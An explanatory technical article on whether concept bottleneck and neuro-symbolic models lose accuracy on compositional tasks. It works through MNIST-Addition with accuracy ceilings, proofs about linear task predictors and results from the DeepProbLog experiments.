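# Do concept-based interpretable models lose accuracy on tasks that require combining concepts?

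## What are concept-based models, and what is a compositional task?

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that first predicts properties of its input that a person can understand, called concepts, and then uses them to produce its answer. Examples of concepts are "the first image shows a 3" and "this bird has a striped chest". Researchers build these models as an alternative to ordinary neural networks, whose inner workings are hard to understand, and many expect the extra step to reduce accuracy somewhat. Compositional tasks, whose answers depend on how several concepts combine, are a strong test of that expectation. The standard small example is MNIST-Addition, in which a model receives two images from MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits, and must give the sum of the digits.

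### End-to-end networks and concept bottlenecks

An end-to-end network learns the whole path from raw input to answer at once. Training adjusts all its parameters together until its outputs match the correct answers. For MNIST-Addition, the training data consists of pairs of digit images and their sums. The network may learn to represent the two digits separately, but training doesn't require this and it is hard to check, which is why people also call such a network a black box.

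Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the main alternative its usual form. They write the model as

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

where the concept predictor $g$ maps the input $x$ to a list of $k$ concept values, and the task predictor $f$ maps those values to the answer $\hat{y}$. The task predictor never receives $x$. Any information about the image that reaches the answer has to pass through the $k$ concept values, hence "bottleneck". In one of their applications $x$ is a knee x-ray, the concepts are ten clinical findings such as bone spurs, and the answer is the severity of arthritis. For MNIST-Addition a natural choice is twenty yes-or-no concepts, ten for the first image and ten for the second.

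Turning an existing network into a concept bottleneck model takes little work. The designer resizes one layer to have one unit per concept, and adds a term to the training objective that penalises the difference between each unit's output and the true value of its concept. People have to label the concepts in the training data, but the model predicts them itself at test time. Researchers measure the model's task accuracy (how often the final answer is right) and its concept accuracy (how often the predicted concepts are right).

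The concept predictor is usually a deep network because it has to process pixels. The task predictor tends to be small. Barbiero (2026) notes in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* that in most interpretability work it is a linear model, which multiplies each concept by a weight and adds up the results. Linear models are popular because people can read the weights.

### Three ways to train the two parts

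Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes, which differ in what the task predictor learns from.

- In independent training, $g$ learns from images and concept labels, while $f$ learns separately from the true concept labels and the answers. When someone uses the finished model, $f$ receives the predictions of $g$ instead, including mistakes of a kind that never occurred in its training data.
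- In sequential training, $g$ learns first in the same way. The designer then freezes it and trains $f$ on its predictions. If $g$ often confuses 4 and 9, $f$ can adjust to that.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising, over all training examples,

$$L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda\, L_C(g(x), c)$$

Here $L_Y$ measures the error in the answer, $L_C$ measures the error in the concepts, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept error. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network. As $\lambda$ grows very large, joint training approaches the sequential scheme.

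The choice of training method involves a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. According to Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, joint training often gives the best task accuracy, but the concepts can drift from their intended meanings because they are also trained to improve that accuracy. Independent training keeps the concepts closest to what people mean by them but tends to perform worse. Zhang and colleagues regard sequential training as the compromise.

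### Hard and soft concept values

Suppose the first image is a sloppy 3. The concept predictor might assign probability 0.7 to "3" and 0.25 to "8", and spread the rest over the other digits. Soft concept values are these probabilities, while hard concept values are yes-or-no decisions, in this case yes for "3" and no for every other digit. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes the usual way to convert soft values to hard ones. For concepts that can occur together, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, the model applies a threshold to each probability. For concepts that exclude each other, such as the ten digits, it picks the most probable one. Some models pass on a third kind of value, the raw scores (logits) from which the probabilities are computed.

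Soft values preserve uncertainty, so a task predictor that receives 0.7 and 0.25 has more information than one that receives only "3". They are also more common, which *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) attributes to task accuracy comparable to that of models without concepts. However, soft values can also encode information about the answer that is unrelated to the concept's meaning, especially under joint training. This problem, called leakage, is why *CB-SLICE* (2026), a method that uses concepts to explain where a model fails, adopts hard values. Any comparison of accuracies therefore has to record which kind of value each model used, because a soft bottleneck may pass on more information than its concept labels suggest.

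### Models that are given the rule

In a concept bottleneck model, the task predictor $f$ learns from data how concepts determine the answer. This seems unnecessary for addition, whose rule is already known. In this comparison, a neuro-symbolic model keeps the neural concept predictor but replaces the learned $f$ with explicit logical or arithmetic rules. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, treat the two families as closely related, because supplying the rule amounts to fixing the task predictor in advance.

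The supplied rule also makes it possible to do without concept labels. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) showed how with DeepProbLog, a programming language that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic. Their program for MNIST-Addition has two parts, a network that assigns probabilities to the digits 0 to 9 for a single image, and a one-line definition of the sum. The training data consist of image pairs and their sums, with no digit labels at all. The model computes the probability of a sum by going through every pair of digits that produces it:

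$$p(y \mid x_1, x_2) = \sum_{c_1 + c_2 = y} p(c_1 \mid x_1)\; p(c_2 \mid x_2)$$

Manhaeve and colleagues give a small example with an image of a 0 and an image of a 1. In this example, the network currently gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and the corresponding probabilities for the second image are 0.2 and 0.6. The digits add up to 1 if they are 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, so the probability of that sum is $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.5$. Training raises this probability, which increases by 0.6 for each unit of probability added to "the first image is a 0", but by only 0.2 for each unit added to "the first image is a 1". Training on the sum therefore pushes the network towards the correct digit for the first image, even though nobody labelled that image. Over thousands of pairs, the network can learn the digits this way.

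*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) surveys reasoning shortcuts, in which a model reaches correct answers through concepts that do not have their intended meaning.

Neuro-symbolic systems differ in when they apply the rule. DeepProbLog applies it every time the model produces an answer. The Semantic Loss uses it only during training, to penalize concepts and answers that contradict each other. Marconato and colleagues point out that a model trained this way can still give an answer that breaks the rule.

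### What makes a task compositional

Each image in MNIST-Addition shows one of ten digits, so there are 100 ordered pairs and 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18. One pair gives 0, ten pairs give 9, and one pair gives 18. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023) expresses the task as logical rules, one for each ordered pair, and each rule joins two concepts with an "and". For example, the sum is 3 if the digits are 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0.

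A compositional task is one where no single concept settles the answer and the effect of one concept depends on another. In MNIST-Addition, where the task is to add the digits shown in two images, knowing that the first digit is a 3 still leaves ten possible sums, from 3 to 12. The effect of the first digit also depends on the second. Changing the first digit from 3 to 5 makes the sum 8 if the second digit is a 3, but stops it from being 8 if the second digit is a 5. Bortolotti and colleagues use a variant, MNIST-SumParity, that asks only whether the sum is odd. Knowing just one digit doesn't help predict the answer, because half of the ten possible values of the other digit make the sum odd and half make it even.

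Bird identification usually works differently. Koh and colleagues' model predicts 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour and beak shape, and passes them to a single linear layer that chooses among 200 species. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller version with two species of sparrow and six attributes, three pointing to each species. No single attribute is decisive here either, but a linear model gives a striped chest the same weight whatever the bird's eyebrow looks like, and only has to add up the evidence for each species.

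Marconato and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. The effect of the pedestrian depends on the light, since a pedestrian changes nothing when the light is already red. But a red light alone is enough to require a stop, so this rule requires much less combining of concepts than addition does.

Addition is an awkward example of a compositional task because it is about the simplest way to combine numbers. If a model may output the sum as a number, a linear task predictor can compute it exactly by giving "shows a 3" a weight of 3, "shows a 5" a weight of 5, and so on for both images. The dependence between digits appears when the model must classify each candidate sum separately as correct or incorrect. How hard a compositional task is for a given model therefore depends partly on how its designers encode the concepts and the answer.

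### Why people want concepts, and why they expect to pay for them

Concepts let a person inspect a prediction and correct it. Suppose a model that adds two digits answers 13 for a 3 and a 5. With an end-to-end network, the user learns only that the answer is wrong. With a concept bottleneck model, the user can see that the model classified the 3 as an 8, change that value, and let the task predictor recompute the sum. Bogani and colleagues give the example of a model that names the wrong bird species because it failed to detect the bird's striped chest; switching that concept on corrects the species. In medicine, the user might be a radiologist who recognises that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image. This kind of correction requires that each value represents the concept it is named after and that the answer depends only on the concepts. If the model also has a side channel,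 a path from input to answer that bypasses the concepts, the mistake can persist after the user corrects the concept.

According to Koh and colleagues, end-to-end networks soon outperformed concept-based systems published in 2009 for recognising faces and animals, which created the impression that using concepts reduces accuracy. Their own bottleneck models came close to end-to-end accuracy on x-rays and birds, but *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still describes a drop in accuracy as a frequent result of relying on concepts alone.

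*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) treats interpretability as a constraint that shrinks the set of models one may choose from. On this view, a trade-off exists only when no accurate model is interpretable. Since $f(g(x))$ is a function from input to answer, a sufficiently flexible end-to-end network could also represent it, so a bottleneck cannot raise the best accuracy attainable in principle. It can still help in practice, because training data are limited and concept labels or rules add information that the answers alone do not provide.

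Others reject this expectation as a general rule. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and criticises a well-known diagram of it from the American defence research agency DARPA, whose axes have no units. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also finds no scientific evidence for a general trade-off. The 2018 argument is strongest for data whose features already mean something to people. A single pixel of a handwritten digit means nothing by itself, so the argument leaves the question rather open for images.

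### Four places where accuracy can go missing

In MNIST-Addition, the two digits completely determine the sum, so a model with a bottleneck of digit concepts can in principle score perfectly. If a concept-based model still does worse, the cause must be more specific than having a bottleneck.

One possible cause of lost accuracy is missing information. In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) built a version of the digit-addition task without the concepts for 0 and 1. Images of 0 and 1 then both produce "no" for all eight remaining digits, so with hard concept values no task predictor can tell 0 + 5 from 1 + 5. According to *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), incomplete concept labels are likely to be common in real applications.

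The task predictor may also be too simple to combine the concepts, even when they are complete. Debot and colleagues say that linear layers cannot solve complex tasks. A larger neural network can replace them, but then the step from concepts to answer becomes a black box.

Concept errors are another cause. Misclassifying one digit makes the sum wrong unless an error in the other digit cancels it. End-to-end networks also misjudge images, so concept errors create an accuracy gap only if the concept-based model makes more of them or loses more accuracy from each one.

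The last cause lies outside the architecture, in what people supply for training. Typical set-ups for MNIST-Addition differ a good deal:

| Model | Sums | Digit labels | Rule of addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end network | yes | no | no |
| Concept bottleneck model | yes | yes | no |
| Neuro-symbolic model | yes | usually no | yes |

A concept bottleneck model may beat an end-to-end network because it was trained with two extra labels per example, and a neuro-symbolic model may beat it because it was given a rule that the network had to learn from sums alone. These differences in supervision can hide a loss of accuracy caused by the bottleneck as easily as they can create the appearance of one.

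## When must a concept bottleneck lose accuracy?

A concept bottleneck must lose accuracy only if no choice of weights and no amount of training data could prevent the loss. MNIST-Addition is small enough that we can calculate exactly how much missing concepts, an overly simple task predictor and misread digits each reduce accuracy.

### Concepts that leave something out

The best any model can do with an input $x$ is to give the most probable answer. Averaged over all inputs, the accuracy of this strategy is

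$$A_X = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_y\, p(y \mid x)\big]$$

A task predictor that receives only the concept values $c$ has to give the same answer for every input that produces those values. Its best possible accuracy is

$$A_C = \mathbb{E}_c\big[\max_y\, p(y \mid c)\big]$$

For each answer $y$, $p(y \mid c)$ is the average of $p(y \mid x)$ over the inputs that share $c$. The maximum of an average is never larger than the average of the maxima, so $A_C \le A_X$. A more powerful task predictor cannot exceed this bound.

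The two accuracies are equal when all inputs with the same concept values also have the same best answer. A sufficient concept set guarantees this. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines a concept set as sufficient when $I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$, meaning that the input reveals almost nothing more about the answer once the concepts are known. Accuracy can be equal even without sufficiency. Suppose a disease has probability 0.9 given one x-ray and 0.7 given another. Concepts that fail to distinguish the two x-rays lose information, but accuracy does not fall because the best guess is "disease" in both cases.

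In MNIST-Addition the two digits settle the sum, so the full set of digit concepts is sufficient. The version that Debot and colleagues built without the concepts for 0 and 1 is not. There, a task predictor that receives hard values has to guess between 0 and 1. If all ten digits are equally common, there are three cases:

- Neither image shows a 0 or a 1. This has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the model can always get the sum right.
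- Exactly one image shows a 0 or a 1. This has probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Two neighbouring sums are equally likely, so the best guess is right half the time.
- Both images show a 0 or a 1. This has probability 0.04. The sum is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the best guess is 1, which is again right half the time.

The ceiling is therefore

$$0.64 + \frac{0.32}{2} + \frac{0.04}{2} = 0.82$$

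or 82%. (MNIST has slightly more 1s than 0s, which moves the figure by a few tenths of a point.) Debot and colleagues' measurements respect this ceiling. On the reduced concept set, their bottleneck reached 72.5% with a small neural network as task predictor, 76.5% with boosted decision trees and 77.6% with a single tree. The models in that experiment that scored above 82% all had another path from the image to the answer.

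The loss of accuracy depends on which distinctions disappear and whether the task needs them, so the number of missing concepts can be a poor guide. Deleting only the concept for 0 would not lower accuracy, because 0 would be the only digit for which all nine remaining concepts are "no". Deleting the concept for 2 as well would make 0 and 2 indistinguishable. The ceiling for the sum would again be 82%, but a model that only has to predict whether the sum is odd could still be perfect, because 0 and 2 are both even.

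Missing concepts also do less harm when the remaining ones are correlated with them. *Concept frustration* (2026) derives the best achievable accuracy for a simple synthetic model with normally distributed concepts and a linear task. In this model, a predictor can recover part of the missing concepts' signal from their correlations with the known ones, and losing the rest lowers the best achievable accuracy. In MNIST-Addition, the two digits are independent, so even a clearly legible 5 in the second image doesn't help determine whether the first image showed a 0 or a 1.

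The 82% figure assumes hard values. With soft values, a 1 might get a slightly higher probability of being a 7 than a 0 does, and a task predictor could learn to use that difference to tell them apart. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) identifies the reason: ordinary training requires each concept unit to predict its concept, but doesn't prevent it from carrying other information. The bound $A_C \le A_X$ still holds if $c$ stands for the numbers the model actually passes on. Espinosa Zarlenga varied the number of training concepts for bird recognition and found that a small set hurt independently trained bottlenecks more than those trained in other ways. One would expect this, because independent training leaves the least room for extra information.

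### An information ceiling on real photographs

Researchers can't calculate the accuracy ceiling for bird photographs as they can for digits, but they can estimate how well the concept labels alone identify a species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) did so in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, using the field's standard bird dataset of 11,788 images of 200 species. For each image, one crowd worker had recorded which of 312 attributes the bird had. The researchers trained three kinds of classifier to predict the species from these annotations alone, and the best reached 37.5% accuracy. The reported accuracies of widely used concept-based models on the same dataset are above 70%.

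This figure isn't a strict upper limit, and Saralajew and colleagues don't present it as one. The annotations contain mistakes, and a network given the photograph may pick up differences of degree that a yes-or-no label discards. A trained classifier also gives only a lower bound on the accuracy attainable from the labels, so more data might raise the figure. Still, the gap of thirty-odd points is large enough to raise the question of where the extra accuracy comes from.

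The accuracy ceiling depends heavily on how people assign the concept labels. Koh and colleagues replaced the individual annotations with a majority vote for each species and kept 112 attributes, a procedure that later work adopted. Every photograph of a species then has the same labels, even if a branch hides the bird's legs. Since no two species share the same list, a lookup table can turn correct labels into the correct species every time. This raises the formal ceiling to 100%, although the photographs are unchanged. But about one label in five now disagrees with what the annotator recorded for that image, so a concept predictor can get nearly all the labels right only by recognising the species first. This probably explains why Debot and colleagues list the bird concepts as complete while Saralajew and colleagues call them incomplete.

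Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete concept sets are normal in practice, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. One piece of evidence is that models that get their concepts from automatic pipelines are still less accurate than opaque networks, which Espinosa Zarlenga attributes to missing information in the concepts. This inference is not quite safe, because such models usually end in a linear layer, which can fail even when the concept set is complete.

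### A task predictor that is too simple

The smallest example is exclusive or (XOR), where the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is true. A linear threshold multiplies the concepts by weights, adds a constant, and answers "yes" if

$$w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + b > 0$$

To compute XOR it would have to satisfy four conditions at once. The two "no" cases (neither concept true, both true) require

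$$b \le 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$$

and the two "yes" cases require

$$w_1 + b > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_2 + b > 0$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$. Adding the last two gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. These cannot both be true, so no weights satisfy all four conditions, and a linear threshold gets at most three of the four cases right.

Minsky and Papert showed in 1969 that the perceptron, an early single-layer neural network, cannot learn XOR. According to *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025), they convinced many researchers to give up on neural networks for over a decade. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) use XOR to show that sufficient concepts do not guarantee accuracy. The two concepts together determine the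 answer, but a linear task predictor still fails.

A toy experiment in *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) shows how much accuracy a linear task predictor can lose. Each image contains one to four shapes, each a square or circle in orange or blue, and the task predictor receives every shape and colour without error. One task is to detect images with an orange square or a blue circle, and the other is to detect images with exactly one blue shape. A linear layer scored 76.6% and 67.7% on the two tasks, while a neural network with a single hidden layer of 16 units scored 95.3% and 98.2%. The second task involves only one attribute, but the answer goes from "no" to "yes" and back to "no" as the number of blue shapes grows, and a fixed weight on blueness can only push the prediction in one direction.

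The question "is the sum 1?" has the same shape. With ten yes-or-no concepts for each image, exactly one concept per image is true, so a linear score for the digits $i$ and $j$ reduces to $a_i + b_j + t$, one weight for each digit plus a constant. The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) should give a positive score and the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) should not:

$$a_0 + b_1 + t > 0, \qquad a_1 + b_0 + t > 0$$
$$a_0 + b_0 + t \le 0, \qquad a_1 + b_1 + t \le 0$$

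Each line adds up to $a_0 + a_1 + b_0 + b_1 + 2t$, which would have to be both positive and not positive.

The same argument works for every sum from 1 to 17. Each of these sums has at least two pairs of the form $(i, j)$ and $(i+1, j-1)$. Swapping their second digits gives $(i, j-1)$ and $(i+1, j)$, whose sums are one too low and one too high, and this leads to the same contradiction between the four scores. For example, swapping the second digits of 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 gives 3 + 4 and 4 + 5, which no longer sum to 8. The argument doesn't apply to 0 and 18, because each has a single pair. A detector for 0 can give a weight of 1 to "the first digit is 0" and to "the second digit is 0" and require a total above 1.5. For any other sum, a linear detector with no false positives can detect only one of the pairs that produce it. In Debot and colleagues' experiment, a linear bottleneck got none of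 the sums right.

Replacing the weights with nonlinear functions doesn't help. Barbiero describes neural additive models, which pass each concept through its own small neural network and add up the results. The proof still applies to these models because it only requires the score to be a term for the first digit plus a term for the second, whatever the values of $a_i$ and $b_j$ and however complicated the functions that produce them.

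### How the coding of the answer changes the result

All of this assumes nineteen separate yes-or-no decisions, one for each possible sum. A classifier can instead compute a score for each sum and choose the highest. It usually also applies a softmax, a function that turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. Now a linear task predictor can add perfectly. Give the sum $s$ the score

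$$z_s = s(i + j) - \frac{s^2}{2}$$

This is linear in the concepts: "the first digit is $i$" has weight $s \cdot i$, the second image works the same way, and $-s^2/2$ is a constant. To see why the right sum wins, rewrite the score as

$$z_s = \frac{(i+j)^2}{2} - \frac{(s - i - j)^2}{2}$$

The first term is the same for every candidate sum, and the second is smallest when $s = i + j$. For the digits 3 and 5, the sum 8 scores 32, while 7 and 9 both score 31.5. Multiplying all the weights and constants by ten widens the margin from 0.5 to 5 and gives the right sum a probability of about 99%.

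The concepts and weights are no more complicated than before, but each score is now compared with the others. A single threshold can only separate large values of $i + j$ from small ones, whereas comparing a score with both its neighbours picks out the band between $s - \tfrac12$ and $s + \tfrac12$.

This trick depends on having many ordered answers. With only two, such as "odd" and "even", comparing two linear scores is the same as checking whether their difference is positive, which is again a linear threshold. A linear task predictor therefore cannot solve MNIST-SumParity, the variant that asks whether the sum is odd, with or without a softmax. The 100 digit pairs split into 25 groups of four, each made from one even and one odd digit for each image, for example (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Each group is a copy of XOR, so a linear task predictor gets at least one pair in four wrong,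 and its accuracy is at most 75% even with perfect concepts. Answering "odd" whenever at least one digit is odd achieves 75%.

Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, call a linear layer insufficient for digit addition and use a bilinear one with a softmax instead. The construction above shows that a linear layer is enough for hard digits, but the bilinear layer has an advantage when the concept values are soft. Suppose the concept predictor gives each of two sloppy digits a probability of 0.6 of being a 4 and 0.4 of being a 9. The possible sums are 8, 13 and 18. The linear construction uses the average digit for each image, 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6, and answers 12, which is not a possible sum.

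A bilinear layer has a weight for every pair of digits. If $p$ and $q$ are the lists of digit probabilities for the two images, it scores the sum $s$ as

$$z_s = \sum_{i,j} W^{s}_{ij}\, p_i\, q_j$$

Setting $W^{s}_{ij}$ to 1 when $i + j = s$ and to 0 otherwise makes $z_s$ the total probability of all pairs that add up to $s$, which is the formula DeepProbLog uses. In the example, 8 scores 0.36, 13 scores 0.48 and 18 scores 0.16, so the layer outputs 13. This layer needs 100 weights for each sum, compared with 20 weights and a constant for the linear layer.

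Other task predictors can represent addition too. A small neural network can first compute the number $u = i + j$ and then form a narrow bump around each sum from units that output $\max(0, \cdot)$:

$$\max(0,\, u - s + 1) - 2\max(0,\, u - s) + \max(0,\, u - s - 1)$$

This equals 1 when $u = s$ and 0 for every other whole number. Neighbouring bumps can share units, so about twenty hidden units cover all nineteen sums. A decision tree can split on the first digit and then on the second, which takes at most 100 leaves. A set of rules needs one rule for each of the 100 pairs.

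Another option is to keep the linear layer and change the concepts. If "the first image shows a 3 and the second a 5" is itself a concept, a single weight connects it to the sum 8. *Neural Concept Verifier* calls such concepts linear-sufficient and gives good reasons not to rely on them. They are harder to detect in an image, they become less interpretable as they become more specific, and a concept designed for one task may be useless for another. Using them in effect moves the combining step into the concept predictor, where nobody can inspect it.

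Learned rules are a compromise between a readable linear layer and an opaque neural network. Debot and Marra note that more rules can represent more functions. A complete table of rules for only 100 cases is still short enough to read.

### Misread digits

Now suppose the task predictor adds perfectly, and the concept predictor reads each digit correctly with probability $a$. If errors on the two images are independent, both digits are right with probability $a^2$. With $a = 0.99$ that is

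$$0.99^2 = 0.9801$$

or about 98%. Two wrong digits can cancel, as when a model reads 3 + 5 as 4 + 4, but both are wrong in only one case in 10,000, so cancellation can add no more than 0.01 of a percentage point. For small error rates, then, adding two digits roughly doubles the error.

*A-NeSI* (2022), a method for approximate neuro-symbolic inference, uses the same calculation as its reference point. The formula can also be used to work out digit accuracy from sum accuracy. *Π-NeSy* (2025), another neuro-symbolic method, gets 99.0% of the sums right, which corresponds to about 99.5% accuracy on single digits. Marconato and colleagues trained both their bilinear bottleneck and DeepProbLog on all their addition data at once and report around 99% concept accuracy and 96% task accuracy for the two models. That task accuracy is somewhat below the 98% the formula predicts, but the figures are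 rounded, and a true concept accuracy of 98.5% would lower the expected task accuracy to 97%.

How much a concept error reduces accuracy depends on the rule that combines the concepts. Misreading one digit always changes the sum of the digits. If the task is only to determine whether the sum is odd, some errors don't matter, such as reading a 3 as a 5. In bird recognition, many attributes serve as evidence, so one wrong attribute may not change the predicted species.

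These errors shouldn't be blamed on the bottleneck, because an end-to-end network also has to read the digits in some form, even though it never has to commit to one. Suppose a network maps two images directly to their sum, and the second image shows a known digit, say a 5. Subtracting 5 from the output gives a reading of the first digit. If we repeat this with many second images, subtracting the known digit each time, the readings are wrong exactly as often as the network's sums. A network that gets 98% of sums right can therefore be used to read a single digit with 98% accuracy, even if no unit inside it represents "3".

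In MNIST-Addition, the two images are independent, and each depends only on its own digit. DeepProbLog's formula therefore gives the exact probability of each sum given both images when it receives the true digit probabilities. Even a perfect end-to-end network could do no better than choose the most probable sum. A bottleneck that passes on accurate soft values and combines them correctly gives the same answer, because the formula uses nothing from the images except the two lists of digit probabilities.

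A hard bottleneck can do slightly worse. In the example with two sloppy digits, it predicts 4 for both and outputs 8, which is right with probability 0.36, while the most probable sum is 13, with probability 0.48. It loses accuracy even though the true digits are a sufficient concept set, because hard predictions discard the concept predictor's uncertainty. On MNIST the effect has to be small: if the hard bottleneck already gets 98% of sums right, keeping the uncertainty can add at most two percentage points.

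### From what a model can represent to what it learns

In theory, a concept bottleneck need not lose accuracy on addition if the digit concepts are complete, the model passes on its uncertainty about them, and the task predictor can represent the rule. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. A bilinear layer has to learn from data the 1,900 weights that the construction above specifies directly, and a decision tree can learn the rule for 0 + 0 only if the training set contains such pairs.

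A trained bottleneck can also be more accurate than a trained standard model. Koh and colleagues showed this for a simple case in which the concepts depend linearly on the input and the answer depends linearly on the concepts, with random noise in both. They compared an independently trained bottleneck with a standard model by excess error, which is how far a model's squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. As the training set grows, the bottleneck has the lower excess error if there are few concepts relative to input dimensions and the concepts are much less noisy than the answers. The concept labels then split one hard estimation problem into two easier ones. The result doesn't transfer directly to digit addition, which is not linear regression on pixels, but with limited data an end-to-end network may still fall further short of $A_X$ than a bottleneck does.

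## How do models that are given the rule of addition compare with end-to-end networks?

Models with a built-in rule of addition are slightly more accurate than end-to-end networks at adding the numbers shown in two images when training data is plentiful, and far more accurate when it is scarce. The best-known evidence comes from Manhaeve and colleagues, who compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary convolutional network trained on the same image pairs.

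### How sums can train a digit classifier

DeepProbLog's addition program combines a digit-recognition network with a one-line definition of the sum. *XLOG* (2026) presents a newer engine for such programs and still uses this one as its standard example. Suppose a training example contains an image of a 0, an image of a 1 and the label 1, which is their sum. One training step then runs as follows.

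1. The network outputs digit probabilities for each image. Say the first image gets 0.9 for "0" and 0.1 for "1", and the second gets 0.2 for "0" and 0.8 for "1".
2. The system adds up the probabilities of the two digit pairs that fit the label, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0:

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74$$

3. The loss is the negative logarithm of this number, $-\ln 0.74 \approx 0.30$. It would be zero if the model gave the correct sum a probability of 1.
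4. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute how each weight affects the loss, carries the error back through the additions and multiplications into the digit network, and the optimiser adjusts the weights.

Doing step 2 for all nineteen sums gives the probability of each possible answer. Schellhorn, Mossakowski and Gehrke (2026) identify this operation in *NeSyCat Torch* as a discrete convolution of the two lists of digit probabilities. The same operation gives the probability of each total when someone throws two dice.

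Step 4 has a simple interpretation. The network computes its probabilities from ten raw scores, one per digit. For the score $z_k$ of digit $k$ in the first image, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ln p(y)}{\partial z_k} = p(c_1 = k \mid y) - p(c_1 = k)$$

The right-hand side is the probability of digit $k$ given the sum, minus its probability before the sum is considered. In effect, the rule uses each sum to give each digit a provisional label. In the example, "0" starts at 0.9 for the first image. Of the 0.74 probability assigned to the correct sum, 0.72 comes from the pair 0 + 1, so the probability of "0" rises to 0.72/0.74, or about 0.973. The push on its score is the difference, 0.073. For the second image, "1" goes from 0.8 to 0.973 and gets a larger push, 0.173, because the network was less sure of it. One network handles both images, so both pushes change the same weights.

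At the start of training, these provisional labels are nearly useless. If the network has no preference among the digits, a sum of 7 leaves eight first digits equally likely. But a sum of 0 means that both digits are 0, and a sum of 18 means that both are 9. Once the network recognises 0s, a pair with a 0 and a sum of 7 effectively labels the other image as a 7.

The full benchmark prevents the network from settling on a consistent but wrong code for the digits. If a network always classified a 3 as some digit $d$, it would give two 3s the sum $2d$, which equals 6 only when $d = 3$. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) likewise describes the benchmark's digit combinations as identifying every digit uniquely.

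### The experiment with 30,000, 3,000 and 300 pairs

Manhaeve and colleagues trained both models with only the sums as labels. The baseline was a convolutional network that sorts each pair directly into one of the nineteen sums. They used 500 pairs to monitor training and 5,000 to test the models. The table shows the percentage of test sums each model got right, with the spread across runs.

| Training pairs | DeepProbLog | Convolutional baseline | Difference in points |
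|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.20 ± 0.45 | 93.46 ± 0.49 | 3.7 |
| 3,000 | 92.18 ± 1.57 | 78.32 ± 2.14 | 13.9 |
| 300 | 67.19 ± 25.05 | 23.64 ± 1.75 | 43.6 |

With 3,000 pairs, DeepProbLog comes within about a point of what the baseline achieves with 30,000. With 300 pairs, its average of 67% is still far above the baseline, but the spread is 25 points, so the average is a poor guide to what a single training run will produce. A run one spread below the average would score 42%, still well above the baseline, but a run two spreads below would score 17%, which is lower than the baseline.

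Manhaeve and colleagues attribute the difference to what each model has to learn. The baseline must make a decision for each of the 100 combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog's network only has to recognise ten digits. This matters most when data are scarce. A set of 300 random pairs contains about three examples of each combination, and on average about five combinations don't appear. The same set contains 600 digit images, or about 60 of each digit. With 30,000 pairs, the baseline gets about 300 examples of each combination, which leaves much less room for the rule to help.

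This account is plausible, but the figure of 100 is a worst case. An end-to-end network could develop internal digit detectors and reuse them in every combination, and it would then not have 100 separate problems to learn. The experiment shows that this network generalised poorly from few pairs, but not how much of that was due to its design.

### Training on wrong sums

In another experiment, Manhaeve and colleagues replaced a fraction of the training labels with random numbers from 0 to 18 and tested the models on correct sums. They added a third model whose program includes a rule for the noise.

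| Labels replaced | Convolutional baseline | DeepProbLog | DeepProbLog with a noise rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.46 | 97.20 | 96.64 |
| 20% | 87.85 | 95.78 | 95.96 |
| 40% | 82.49 | 94.50 | 95.58 |
| 60% | 52.67 | 92.90 | 94.12 |
| 80% | 8.79 | 46.42 | 73.22 |

At 60% noise, the baseline gets about half the sums right, while DeepProbLog still gets 92.90%. The correct answer can still be recovered because the random labels are spread across all 19 possible sums. For each pair of digits, about 43% of the labels are correct, including the random ones that are right by chance, while each wrong sum accounts for only about 3%. But a model needs enough examples to tell which sum is most common. DeepProbLog can combine the evidence about a digit from every pair that contains it, which is probably why it tolerates so much noise.

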